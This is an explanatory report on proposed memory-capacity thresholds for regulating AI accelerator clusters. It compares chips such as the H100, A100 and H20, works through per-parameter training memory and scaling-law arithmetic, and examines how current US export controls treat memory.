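# Memory thresholds for AI accelerators and the consumer hardware they may miss

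## AI chips, their memory and the thresholds used to regulate them

A memory threshold is a proposed rule that would require the owner of a cluster (a group of AI chips that work together) to register it or accept monitoring of it once the chips' combined memory passes a set size. Regulators who have set limits on clusters have so far based them on computing speed. But chips of similar speed can have very different amounts of memory, so a limit on speed alone misses a cluster with modest speed and very large memory.

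*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares two Nvidia data-centre chips, the H100 and the older A100. The strictest cluster limit anyone had proposed was the combined speed of 16 H100s. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than that, so their owner would not have to register them, but they hold 4,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for the 16 H100s. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI and now proposes a memory limit of 1,280 GB alongside the speed limit. Anyone drafting such a limit also has to decide how to treat consumer hardware, because gaming cards and desktop computers can hold AI models too, mostly in cheaper kinds of memory.

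### Accelerators and their memory

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training means adjusting the parameters repeatedly as the model processes data, and nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. A computer's main processor can do only a few of these calculations at a time. An AI accelerator is a chip that does thousands of them at once. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally designed to draw images. Google designed its TPUs (tensor processing units) for AI from the start.

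An accelerator can only work on numbers that have reached it, so its memory has to sit close by. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so about 1.7 trillion numbers arrive each second, and the chip must use each one in nearly 600 operations to reach its full computing speed. The computer that the H100 plugs into, called the host, has its own memory, but the link between them carries only 128 billion bytes per second, about a twenty-sixth of the rate at which the H100 reads its own memory. The term "accelerator memory" covers only the memory that an accelerator reads directly at full speed, which excludes the host's.

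Two properties of this memory matter for regulation. Capacity is how much data it holds, in gigabytes (GB), and bandwidth is how fast data moves between it and the processor, in GB per second. Nvidia's datasheet lists two versions of the H100 with 80 GB each, but one moves 3,350 GB per second and the other, a plug-in card, moves 2,000. Capacity limits the size of the model that fits. At two bytes per parameter, 80 GB holds at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer during training, which also needs room for its working data. Bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can work through the data in memory. It can rise from one generation of chips to the next while capacity stays the same. Nvidia says the H100 has nearly twice the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the A100, and more than three times its speed on 16-bit numbers, but its capacity is the same as that of the 80 GB A100.

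Manufacturers build accelerator memory in several ways:

- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another in the same package as the processor. It is fast and costly, and data-centre chips use it. Nvidia's GH200 carries up to 144 GB.
- GDDR is graphics memory that sits on the circuit board around the processor. It is cheaper and slower, and gaming and workstation cards use it. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card launched in 2025, has 32 GB.
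- Unified memory is one pool that a computer's main processor and its graphics processor share. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that went on sale in 2025, has 128 GB. That is more than an H100 holds, but the bandwidth is less than a tenth of the H100's.

### How regulators measure computing speed

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the conversion with an A100, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

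Speed depends on the length of the numbers, and an H100 gets through 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. US export officials deal with this by multiplying speed by length. The result is a score, total processing performance (TPP), whose formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

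TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of a step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet speeds normally include this doubling, so the H100's score is 989 × 16 = 15,824 with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 with 8-bit numbers. The difference is due to rounding. When formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

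Nvidia's datasheet also lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but according to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The export rule requires the figure without sparsity, which is half as large, so a drafter who used the printed figure would double the chip's score.

An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets this at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or a TPP of 15,824. (The draft also gives 15,824 trillion FLOP/s as the speed of 16 H100s. The figures match because TPP multiplies 989 by 16 bits, and the combined speed multiplies it by 16 chips.) An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, or about 0.32 H100-equivalents, so fifty A100s come to 15.8, just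 under a limit of 16. A chip's memory-to-compute ratio is its memory divided by its H100-equivalents. With 80 GB of memory each, the H100 has a ratio of 80 GB per H100-equivalent and the A100 has a ratio of about 254.

### Limits on training runs, chips and clusters

Lawmakers have attached thresholds to three different things. The first is the training run, measured by the total FLOP that go into one model, whatever hardware does the work. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, as Heim and Koessler explain. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law, SB 53, applies from 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman, it mainly requires transparency and incident reporting,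 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, both above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Export controls apply to individual chips. Under the US rule as it stood in February 2025, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to any country, unless an exception applied. The threshold was 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their silicon area. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is just above the main threshold. The rule was more lenient for consumer hardware. Chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt below 4,800 and could qualify for a licence exception at or above it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for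 Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still uses TPP, alongside a limit on memory bandwidth. These rules govern the sale of chips across borders and do not stop anyone from gathering a large number of weaker chips in one place.

Cluster thresholds address that. The main American example was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required any company, organisation or individual with a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, this applied to machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second and with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers would reach that peak. The department's proposed rule kept the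 same peak, raised the link requirement to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre condition (Federal Register, 2024). Owners would have had to notify the department every quarter. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters. Neither the order nor the proposed rule set a memory threshold.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require registration and monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about one six-thousandth of the American figure. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and 16 H100s would take two years to reach that total at full speed, so a developer with one unregistered cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Scher and colleagues chose speed as their main measure because they judged that memory and other chip properties matter less for training. Rahman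 replied in 2026 that every cluster threshold up to then had counted computing speed alone, which gave developers a reason to pick chips with a lot of memory for their speed. The definition in the draft now includes memory.

### Hardware as a stand-in for capability

Regulators want to limit dangerous capabilities, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The amount of computing that goes into a model is a usable substitute. Heim and Koessler justify it with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer errors on their training task as developers use more computing to train them. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. A developer can also estimate the computing for a training run before it begins, and the company that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Because computing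 is expensive, a threshold based on it mostly burdens rich firms. Developers have a reason not to evade the threshold, since using less computing usually produces a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler make this case for training runs, and a limit on clusters is tied less directly to the danger. They point out that an owner can use a cluster to run finished models as well as to train new ones, so owning one is weaker evidence of risk. But an inspector can count chips without knowing what they are computing, which matters a good deal if a developer might hide a training run.

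The standard objection to these thresholds is that they become outdated. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that computing is a doubtful guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of using 5 to 20 times more computing in training. They grant that computing is a crude proxy, but they expect it to become less accurate only gradually. They want the threshold to serve only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself determining which safeguards it needs. They also want regulators to revise the threshold, as the 2023 order told the Commerce Department to do. Whether to raise or lower it is less obvious. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models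 just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it, and so would an increase in the number of small developers who cross it as computing gets cheaper.

Revising a threshold can correct an outdated number, but it does little if the rule measures the wrong quantity. If a regulator halved the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to 8, 25 A100s would still pass under it. They would hold 2,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for the 16 H100s behind the original limit. To cap unregistered A100s at 1,280 GB through a speed limit alone, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 5 H100-equivalents, and anyone who owned even one eight-chip H100 server would then have to register it.

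This matters because of distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on several separate groups of chips joined by slow connections. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), limits on training runs depend on two conditions: dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the limit must stay harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition because each group of chips can be small enough to escape registration, and better algorithms threaten the second. The paper first suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that proved too weak, governments could lower the permitted size of those clusters, but tracking would then be harder and more intrusive.

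## Working out what a memory limit would restrict

A memory limit restricts the size of the models that an unregistered cluster can train. A developer with many small clusters can combine their speed, because each one can process a different share of the training text. But if every cluster has to hold a complete copy of the model, the largest model the developer can train depends on the memory of a single cluster and on how much memory training needs per parameter.

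### Memory needed per parameter

Developers of language models split their training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text. For every parameter, the software then calculates a gradient, a number that shows how the prediction error would change if that parameter rose slightly. A program called the optimizer, usually Adam or its close variant AdamW, then adjusts the parameters. Both keep two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use them to set the direction and size of each adjustment.

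The parameters, also called weights, take up 2 bytes each as 16-bit numbers. A 16-bit number holds only two or three significant digits, though, and a typical adjustment is so small that rounding would wipe it out. Mixed-precision training gets around this by doing most calculations with 16-bit numbers and keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer to adjust. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on dividing this data among many chips, gives the standard count for each parameter:

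- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for the gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for the running average of gradients
- 4 bytes for the running average of their squares

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, and the optimizer accounts for 12 of them. The paper's example is GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up only 3 GB, but developers could not train it on a 32 GB GPU using the ordinary software of the time. For GPT-2, that total comes to 24 GB, and the model's working data needed more than the remaining 8 GB.

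Researchers still use the 16-byte figure, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), but it depends on the training recipe. *BAdam* (2024) counts 18 bytes because it assumes 32-bit gradients. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used fewer bytes for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company stored both running averages in 16 bits with no visible loss of performance, but kept the gradients and the extra copy of the weights in 32 bits. The online case study *Memory* adds these up to 14 bytes: 2 for the weight, 4 for the gradient, 4 for the copy and 4 for the two averages.

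Calculating with shorter numbers saves less memory than one might expect. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* describes training runs with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers that were up to 1.59 times as fast as 16-bit training and about as accurate. But the optimizer's 12 bytes per weight stayed in 32-bit form. The 8-bit recipes also keep two copies of each weight, which together take as much room as one 16-bit copy. Bigger savings require shrinking the optimizer's data. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of AdamW that needs 8 bytes per weight, including the gradient. This version drops the 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds each new weight up or down at random, so that small adjustments survive on average. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme that needs 6 bytes in total. DeepSeek-V3 shows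 that 14 bytes is enough to train a very large model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The evidence that 8 or 6 is enough is weaker, but a regulator should not assume that 14 is the minimum.

None of these counts includes activations, the intermediate results that the chips save while the model processes a batch and reuse to calculate the gradients. Their size depends on the amount of text in the batch. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for one set of activations: the number of text sequences, times the tokens in each, times the numbers that represent each token, times the bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters, represents a token with 16,384 numbers and has 126 layers. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, at two bytes per number, one set takes up 268 million bytes, and one set per layer takes up 34 GB. Training normally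 saves several sets per layer. Developers can discard most of them and recalculate them when needed, which saves memory but takes more time.

### The largest model under the limit

At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds a model with 80 billion parameters. At 14 bytes it holds 91 billion, the figure Rahman gives. Neither figure leaves room for activations, so both are somewhat too high. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) assume in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that software and fragmentation leave only 80 percent of accelerator memory usable for a model's data. That would lower the range to between 64 and 73 billion. *LLM training*, a set of online notes, derives a much higher requirement, about 32 bytes per parameter, from a 2020 example in which a 40 GB GPU could hold a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At that rate the limit would allow only 40 billion, but the example predates much of today's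 memory-saving software.

A gigabyte can mean one billion bytes, but memory makers often count it as 2^30 bytes, or about 1.07 billion. *Memory* gives an H100's reported capacity as 79.65 of these larger units, so 16 of the chips hold about 1,368 billion bytes, enough for 98 billion parameters at 14 bytes each. A rule that sets the limit at "1,280 GB" without defining the gigabyte could mean either of two amounts about 7 percent apart.

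### How much computing such a model can use

The standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is:

C = 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating the gradients takes about four more.

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues measured the best balance, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* (2024) uses 20 as the low end of a realistic range and 200 as the high end. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 91 billion parameters needs 1.82 trillion tokens,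 and training it takes 6 × 91 billion × 1.82 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP.

The ban on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose starts at the same point, but Rahman did not derive the memory limit from it. With D equal to 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N², so the computing rises with the square of the model's size, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* also points out. Halving the bytes per parameter would double the size of the model that fits and quadruple the computing it could use efficiently:

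| Training recipe | Bytes per parameter | Largest model in 1,280 GB | Compute-optimal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision with 32-bit gradients | 18 | 71 billion | 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Standard mixed precision | 16 | 80 billion | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 recipe | 14 | 91 billion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| AdamW in 16 bits with random rounding | 8 | 160 billion | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Leanest scheme, from the 2025 survey | 6 | 213 billion | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

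A cluster's memory matters so much because the compute needed for a compute-optimal run grows with the square of the model's size. At 16 bytes per parameter, the fifty A100s that a limit on speed alone would allow can train a model with 250 billion parameters, whose compute-optimal run is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 1,280 GB cuts the memory to a little under a third and the compute-optimal run to about a tenth. Leading developers already use far more compute than either run. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels that estimate speculative.

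### Training a small model for longer

A developer who cannot fit a larger model can still train a small one on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, which is known as overtraining. The law has this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, and every other letter except N and D is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. E is the error that no amount of training removes. More text shrinks only the last term, so with N fixed, the error falls more and more slowly towards E + A/N^α.

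Training a model on much more text than is optimal for its size can still improve it substantially. In Rahman's simulator, a 91-billion-parameter model trained with the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP, on about 15 times the optimal amount of text, performs as well as a model of the ideal size trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. More than half of the computing is wasted, but the model is still much better than a compute-optimal one trained with 10^24 FLOP. These conversions are uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to runs of at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

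Developers also overtrain on purpose. According to Rahman, running a model over its lifetime usually takes within a factor of ten of the computing used to train it. Smaller models cost less to run, so a developer who expects many users can save money overall by spending more on training a smaller model. Rahman therefore considers the simulator's penalty too harsh for modest overtraining. A memory limit would push developers further toward the smaller, overtrained models that many of them already choose.

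The supply of text eventually limits how much computing a developer can usefully do. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its largest model of that year on 33 trillion tokens. Training a 91-billion-parameter model on that much text would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same model would need 183 trillion tokens. The developer would have to find more text than anyone is known to have collected or repeat the same text, which helps less each time. So the memory limit does not by itself keep a determined developer below 10^24 FLOP, or even 10^25, but it makes the extra computing less productive and means the developer needs many more clusters to supply it.

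### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculation is different for a mixture-of-experts model. Most layers of such a model contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Xu and colleagues distinguish between total parameters, which determine how much memory the model needs, and active parameters, which determine how much computing each token takes. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a token uses one expert that all tokens share and 8 of 256 others, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

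DeepSeek's training run therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But the cluster must store all 671 billion parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts and the optimizer has to update all of them. At 14 bytes each, the parameters take up 9.4 terabytes (TB, or thousands of GB), over seven times the limit. An ordinary model with 37 billion parameters would need the same amount of arithmetic per token but only about 520 GB of memory.

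A memory limit is thus much stricter for mixture-of-experts models than for ordinary ones. If a developer shrank DeepSeek-V3 to 91 billion parameters and kept its proportions, only about 5 billion would be active. The alternative is an ordinary model, which uses all its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest version of DeepSeek-V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and its main training run used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training an ordinary 91-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens could use the same amount of computing, but the model would have about a seventeenth as many parameters to store what it learned.

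At 14 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 22.4 TB. The true figure is probably lower, because DeepSeek trained much of the model with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of AdamW's two. If that saves 2 bytes per parameter, the total is 19.2 TB, still 15 times the limit.

### Sizes of current models

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Xu and colleagues report that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 39 TB in training at 14 bytes each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish the sizes of their models, and estimates vary widely. For GPT-4, which came out in 2023, Xu and colleagues cite estimates from 0.4 to 1.8 trillion parameters.

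Outside researchers have tried to infer the size of newer closed models from how many obscure facts the models get right. For models current in spring 2026, they estimate about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The method is off by more than a factor of two for about a third of models whose size is known, and critics think factual recall is less closely related to size than the researchers claim. But even if GPT-5.5 had only a third of the estimated parameters, training it would take about 45 TB of memory, or 35 times the limit.

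Frontier models have sometimes been much smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, and predicted that the trend towards smaller models would not last. At 14 bytes per parameter, GPT-4o would have needed 2.8 TB of memory, more than twice the limit. A recipe that uses 6 bytes per parameter would reduce that to 1.2 TB, just within the limit.

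### Running a model takes far less memory

A developer who only runs a finished model needs no gradients, optimizer averages or 32-bit copies of the weights. The chips hold the weights and a cache of intermediate results for the text being processed. This cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Xu and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on 13 H100s, while the values held in memory during training would need at least 102.

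In practice, Meta runs the 16-bit version on 16 H100s. The definition in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) covers only clusters with more memory than 16 H100s, so Meta would not have to register such a cluster.

Shorter numbers help much more here than in training, because the weights make up most of the data. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports running it on eight Nvidia H200s, which have 141 GB each and 1,128 GB in total. In 16-bit form, the model would be a borderline case. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 1,250 GB of weights using the larger definition of a gigabyte, or 1,342 billion bytes in total. The weights would fit within the limit under that definition but exceed it under the smaller one.

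DeepSeek trained the experts in DeepSeek-V4 to work with 4-bit weights, so most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters take half a byte each and the model needs somewhat more than 800 GB. An unregistered cluster could run it, although training it would take at least 15 times the permitted memory. The limit would therefore do little to control the use of most open models already released, although Kimi K3 would need 1,400 GB even at half a byte per parameter.

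### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small amount of specialised text. Adjusting every parameter in the usual way takes as much memory per parameter as the original training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The team built 10,000 examples for the final stage of its method, which raised the model's average score on problems such as scheduling and resource allocation from 70 to 77 percent. The optimizer's data was a dominant use of memory, and the team moved some of it to the host computers' memory. Memory use still peaked at 52 to 55 GB on processors with 64 GB each. The team used Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which holds 49,152 GB in its full version, according to Rahman.

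A compute limit would be unlikely to catch this kind of work. The draft agreement bans fine-tuning only above 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 340 billion more tokens. A memory limit would catch this work because even a short run needs a large cluster.

Fine-tuning methods that use less memory weaken this effect. *BAdam* describes a method that adjusts one block of the model at a time and keeps gradients and averages only for that block. It needs 2M + 16M/D gigabytes, where M is the number of parameters in billions and D is now the number of blocks. If each of the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B were one block, the total would be about 860 GB before activations, compared with 7,290 GB at 18 bytes per parameter. The 860 GB figure is an extrapolation, because *BAdam* reports measurements on a model with 8 billion parameters.

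QLoRA saves even more memory by freezing the original weights, storing them in 4 bits and training a small set of added parameters. ApX, which publishes a memory calculator, estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 48 GB. At that ratio, 1,280 GB would be enough for a model with about 1.9 trillion parameters. The owner of an unregistered cluster could probably adapt many of the best open models this way, though training a small set of added parameters may not achieve everything that full fine-tuning can.

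Reinforcement learning involves both running and training a model. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts requires only enough memory to run the model, while adjusting the parameters requires enough to train it. Clusters can send the results to one another as text. A developer could therefore spread the attempts over many unregistered clusters, but would need a larger cluster, or one of the methods that use less memory, to adjust the parameters.

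Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to distribute than the original training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* reports that Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which work on decentralised training, have trained and fine-tuned models with billions of parameters. The limit is therefore more effective against training a large model from scratch than against improving an existing one.

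### Whether each cluster must hold the whole model

All the training figures assume that each cluster holds the complete model. In DiLoCo, the best-known method of distributed training, each cluster trains its own copy for a number of steps, then the clusters exchange their changes and average them. The largest published run of this type that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, had 72.7 billion parameters. By the same calculation, it needs between 1,020 and 1,160 GB, so it would fit under the limit.

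Developers routinely divide a model among many chips inside a data centre, but dividing one between clusters is harder because the links between them are slow. If two clusters each held half the layers of Llama 3.1 405B, the first would have to send the second 268 million bytes of activations for every 8,192 tokens. Xu and colleagues allow one to two milliseconds for such a transfer. At 100 megabits per second, the internet speed that Rahman assumes, it would take 21 seconds, and the second cluster would also have to send gradients back.

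Compression can shorten these transfers but reduces quality somewhat, and Rahman includes it when modelling groups of clusters that share one model. Developers could also use mixture-of-experts models and assign different experts to different clusters. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) proposes such a method for GPUs with little memory. If it worked for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, the memory of one cluster would no longer limit the size of the model a developer could train.

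## Choosing what to measure: capacity, bandwidth or type of memory

A rule on a cluster's memory could limit its total capacity, its total bandwidth, the amount of HBM in it, or the ratio of its memory to its computing speed. The choice depends on what the drafter wants to prevent. A capacity limit mainly restricts training. Bandwidth matters most for running a finished model, because the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text. US export law, the best record of what regulators have tried, has limited the bandwidth of chips and the trade in HBM, but none of the rules described here caps the capacity of a finished chip.

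### What each measure would catch

Capacity is the measure most closely tied to training. Parameters, gradients and optimizer data take up the same number of bytes in any kind of memory, so a drafter can calculate the largest model that fits from the total alone. Its drawback is that slow memory counts as much as fast memory. Ten DGX Spark desktop computers have 1,280 GB of memory, the same as 16 H100s, but less than a sixteenth of the total bandwidth. A capacity limit therefore covers more consumer hardware than a limit on bandwidth or HBM.

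A bandwidth limit would give those desktops much less weight. Sixteen H100s have a total bandwidth of 53,600 GB per second. The table, calculated from the makers' specifications, shows how much memory an owner could hold under a limit set at that bandwidth, and under one set at the computing speed of 16 H100s. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the MI325X is a data-centre chip from AMD.

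| Chip | TPP | Capacity | Bandwidth | Most memory under the speed limit | Most memory under the bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 1,280 GB | 1,280 GB |
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 GB | about 2,000 GB/s | 4,000 GB | 2,080 GB |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 10,176 GB | 1,248 GB |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 2,256 GB | 1,551 GB |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 256 GB | 6,000 GB/s | 3,072 GB | 2,048 GB |

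For these chips, which all use HBM, bandwidth tracks capacity fairly well, and far better than computing speed does. It doesn't work as a substitute for capacity with unified memory, because the same bandwidth limit would allow at least 160 DGX Sparks, which together hold 20,480 GB. The limit would also allow more memory over time if capacity grew faster than bandwidth, as it did from the H100 to the H200, when capacity rose by 76 percent and bandwidth by 43 percent.

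Counting only HBM would exempt nearly all consumer hardware and would be easier to police. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, dominate the world market for HBM. It also cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. But an HBM-only limit would not cover a room with 40 RTX 5090 gaming cards, which together hold 1,280 GB of GDDR. Whether that exemption is an advantage or a loophole depends on how well gaming cards can substitute for data-centre chips.

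The ratio of memory to computing speed is useful for predicting which chips a limit on speed will miss. The H20 has about 640 GB per H100-equivalent, eight times as much as the H100, which is why so much memory fits under the speed limit in the table. A ratio would be an odd threshold, though, because one H20 has the same ratio as a thousand. An owner could even escape the limit by buying more hardware. Fifty A100s have about 254 GB per H100-equivalent, and adding 16 H100s lowers that to 166 while raising the total memory from 4,000 to 5,280 GB. A regulator could at most use a ratio to choose which chip models to look at, and would need another measure to decide how many of them are too many.

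### The 2024 control on HBM as a component

The first US rules on AI chips, from 2022 and 2023, restricted processors but not most sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese firms could still buy in large quantities. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that HBM gives advanced AI models the memory capacity and bandwidth they need.

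The threshold is based on "memory bandwidth density", which is a memory stack's bandwidth in GB per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 2. A stack that covered 100 square millimetres and moved 300 GB per second would have a density of 3, so selling it to China would require a licence. Capacity is not part of the formula, so if a manufacturer doubled the stack's layers without changing its area or bandwidth, it would hold twice as much data but still have a density of 3.

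CSIS instead gives the threshold as 3.3. The difference comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, which can exempt controlled stacks with a density below 3.3. For sales to China, the company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the site that attaches it to the processor. The finished chip must normally stay within the export limits for AI chips. If the packaging site belongs to a Chinese company, it must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the memory units in them. The seller must report any difference of more than 1 percent from the number shipped that it cannot explain. According to CSIS, officials intended to let China keep buying HBM2, which dates from 2016, under strict conditions and to block everything newer.

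The December 2024 control applies only to memory that a manufacturer sells on its own, not to the HBM inside a finished AI chip. Its main targets were Chinese companies that design AI chips, above all Huawei, which bought HBM abroad and attached it to its own processors. A Chinese company could still get advanced HBM by buying it attached to an American processor, as long as the processor was slow enough to stay within the limits on computing performance.

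### The H20

Nvidia had already designed such a chip, the H20. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China for nearly seven months until the October 2023 rule stopped it. The new rule replaced the test for links with one for performance relative to silicon area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that officials wanted to keep buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total power. Officials also created a "grey zone" of weaker chips that exporters had to notify the government about, described in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). For a chip with the H20's performance density, that zone began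 at a TPP of 2,400, slightly above the H20's 2,368.

Neither rule contained a test for memory, so Nvidia could cut the H20's computing speed to about 15 percent of the H100's and still give it more memory and more bandwidth. That combination suits running models. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes one byte. To generate one token, the chip reads all 70 GB and performs about 140 billion operations. The H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its processor is idle most of the time and its low computing speed hardly matters. It can generate 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 on an H100.

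That is a lead of about 20 percent, the same figure that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gave in 2025 for the H20's advantage in running models. The advantage depends on how many people use the chip at once. The chip can read the parameters once for many users, but each user adds arithmetic. In this simplified example, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 is faster beyond about 44. Long texts improve the H20's relative performance, because the chip must also read a separate cache for each user.

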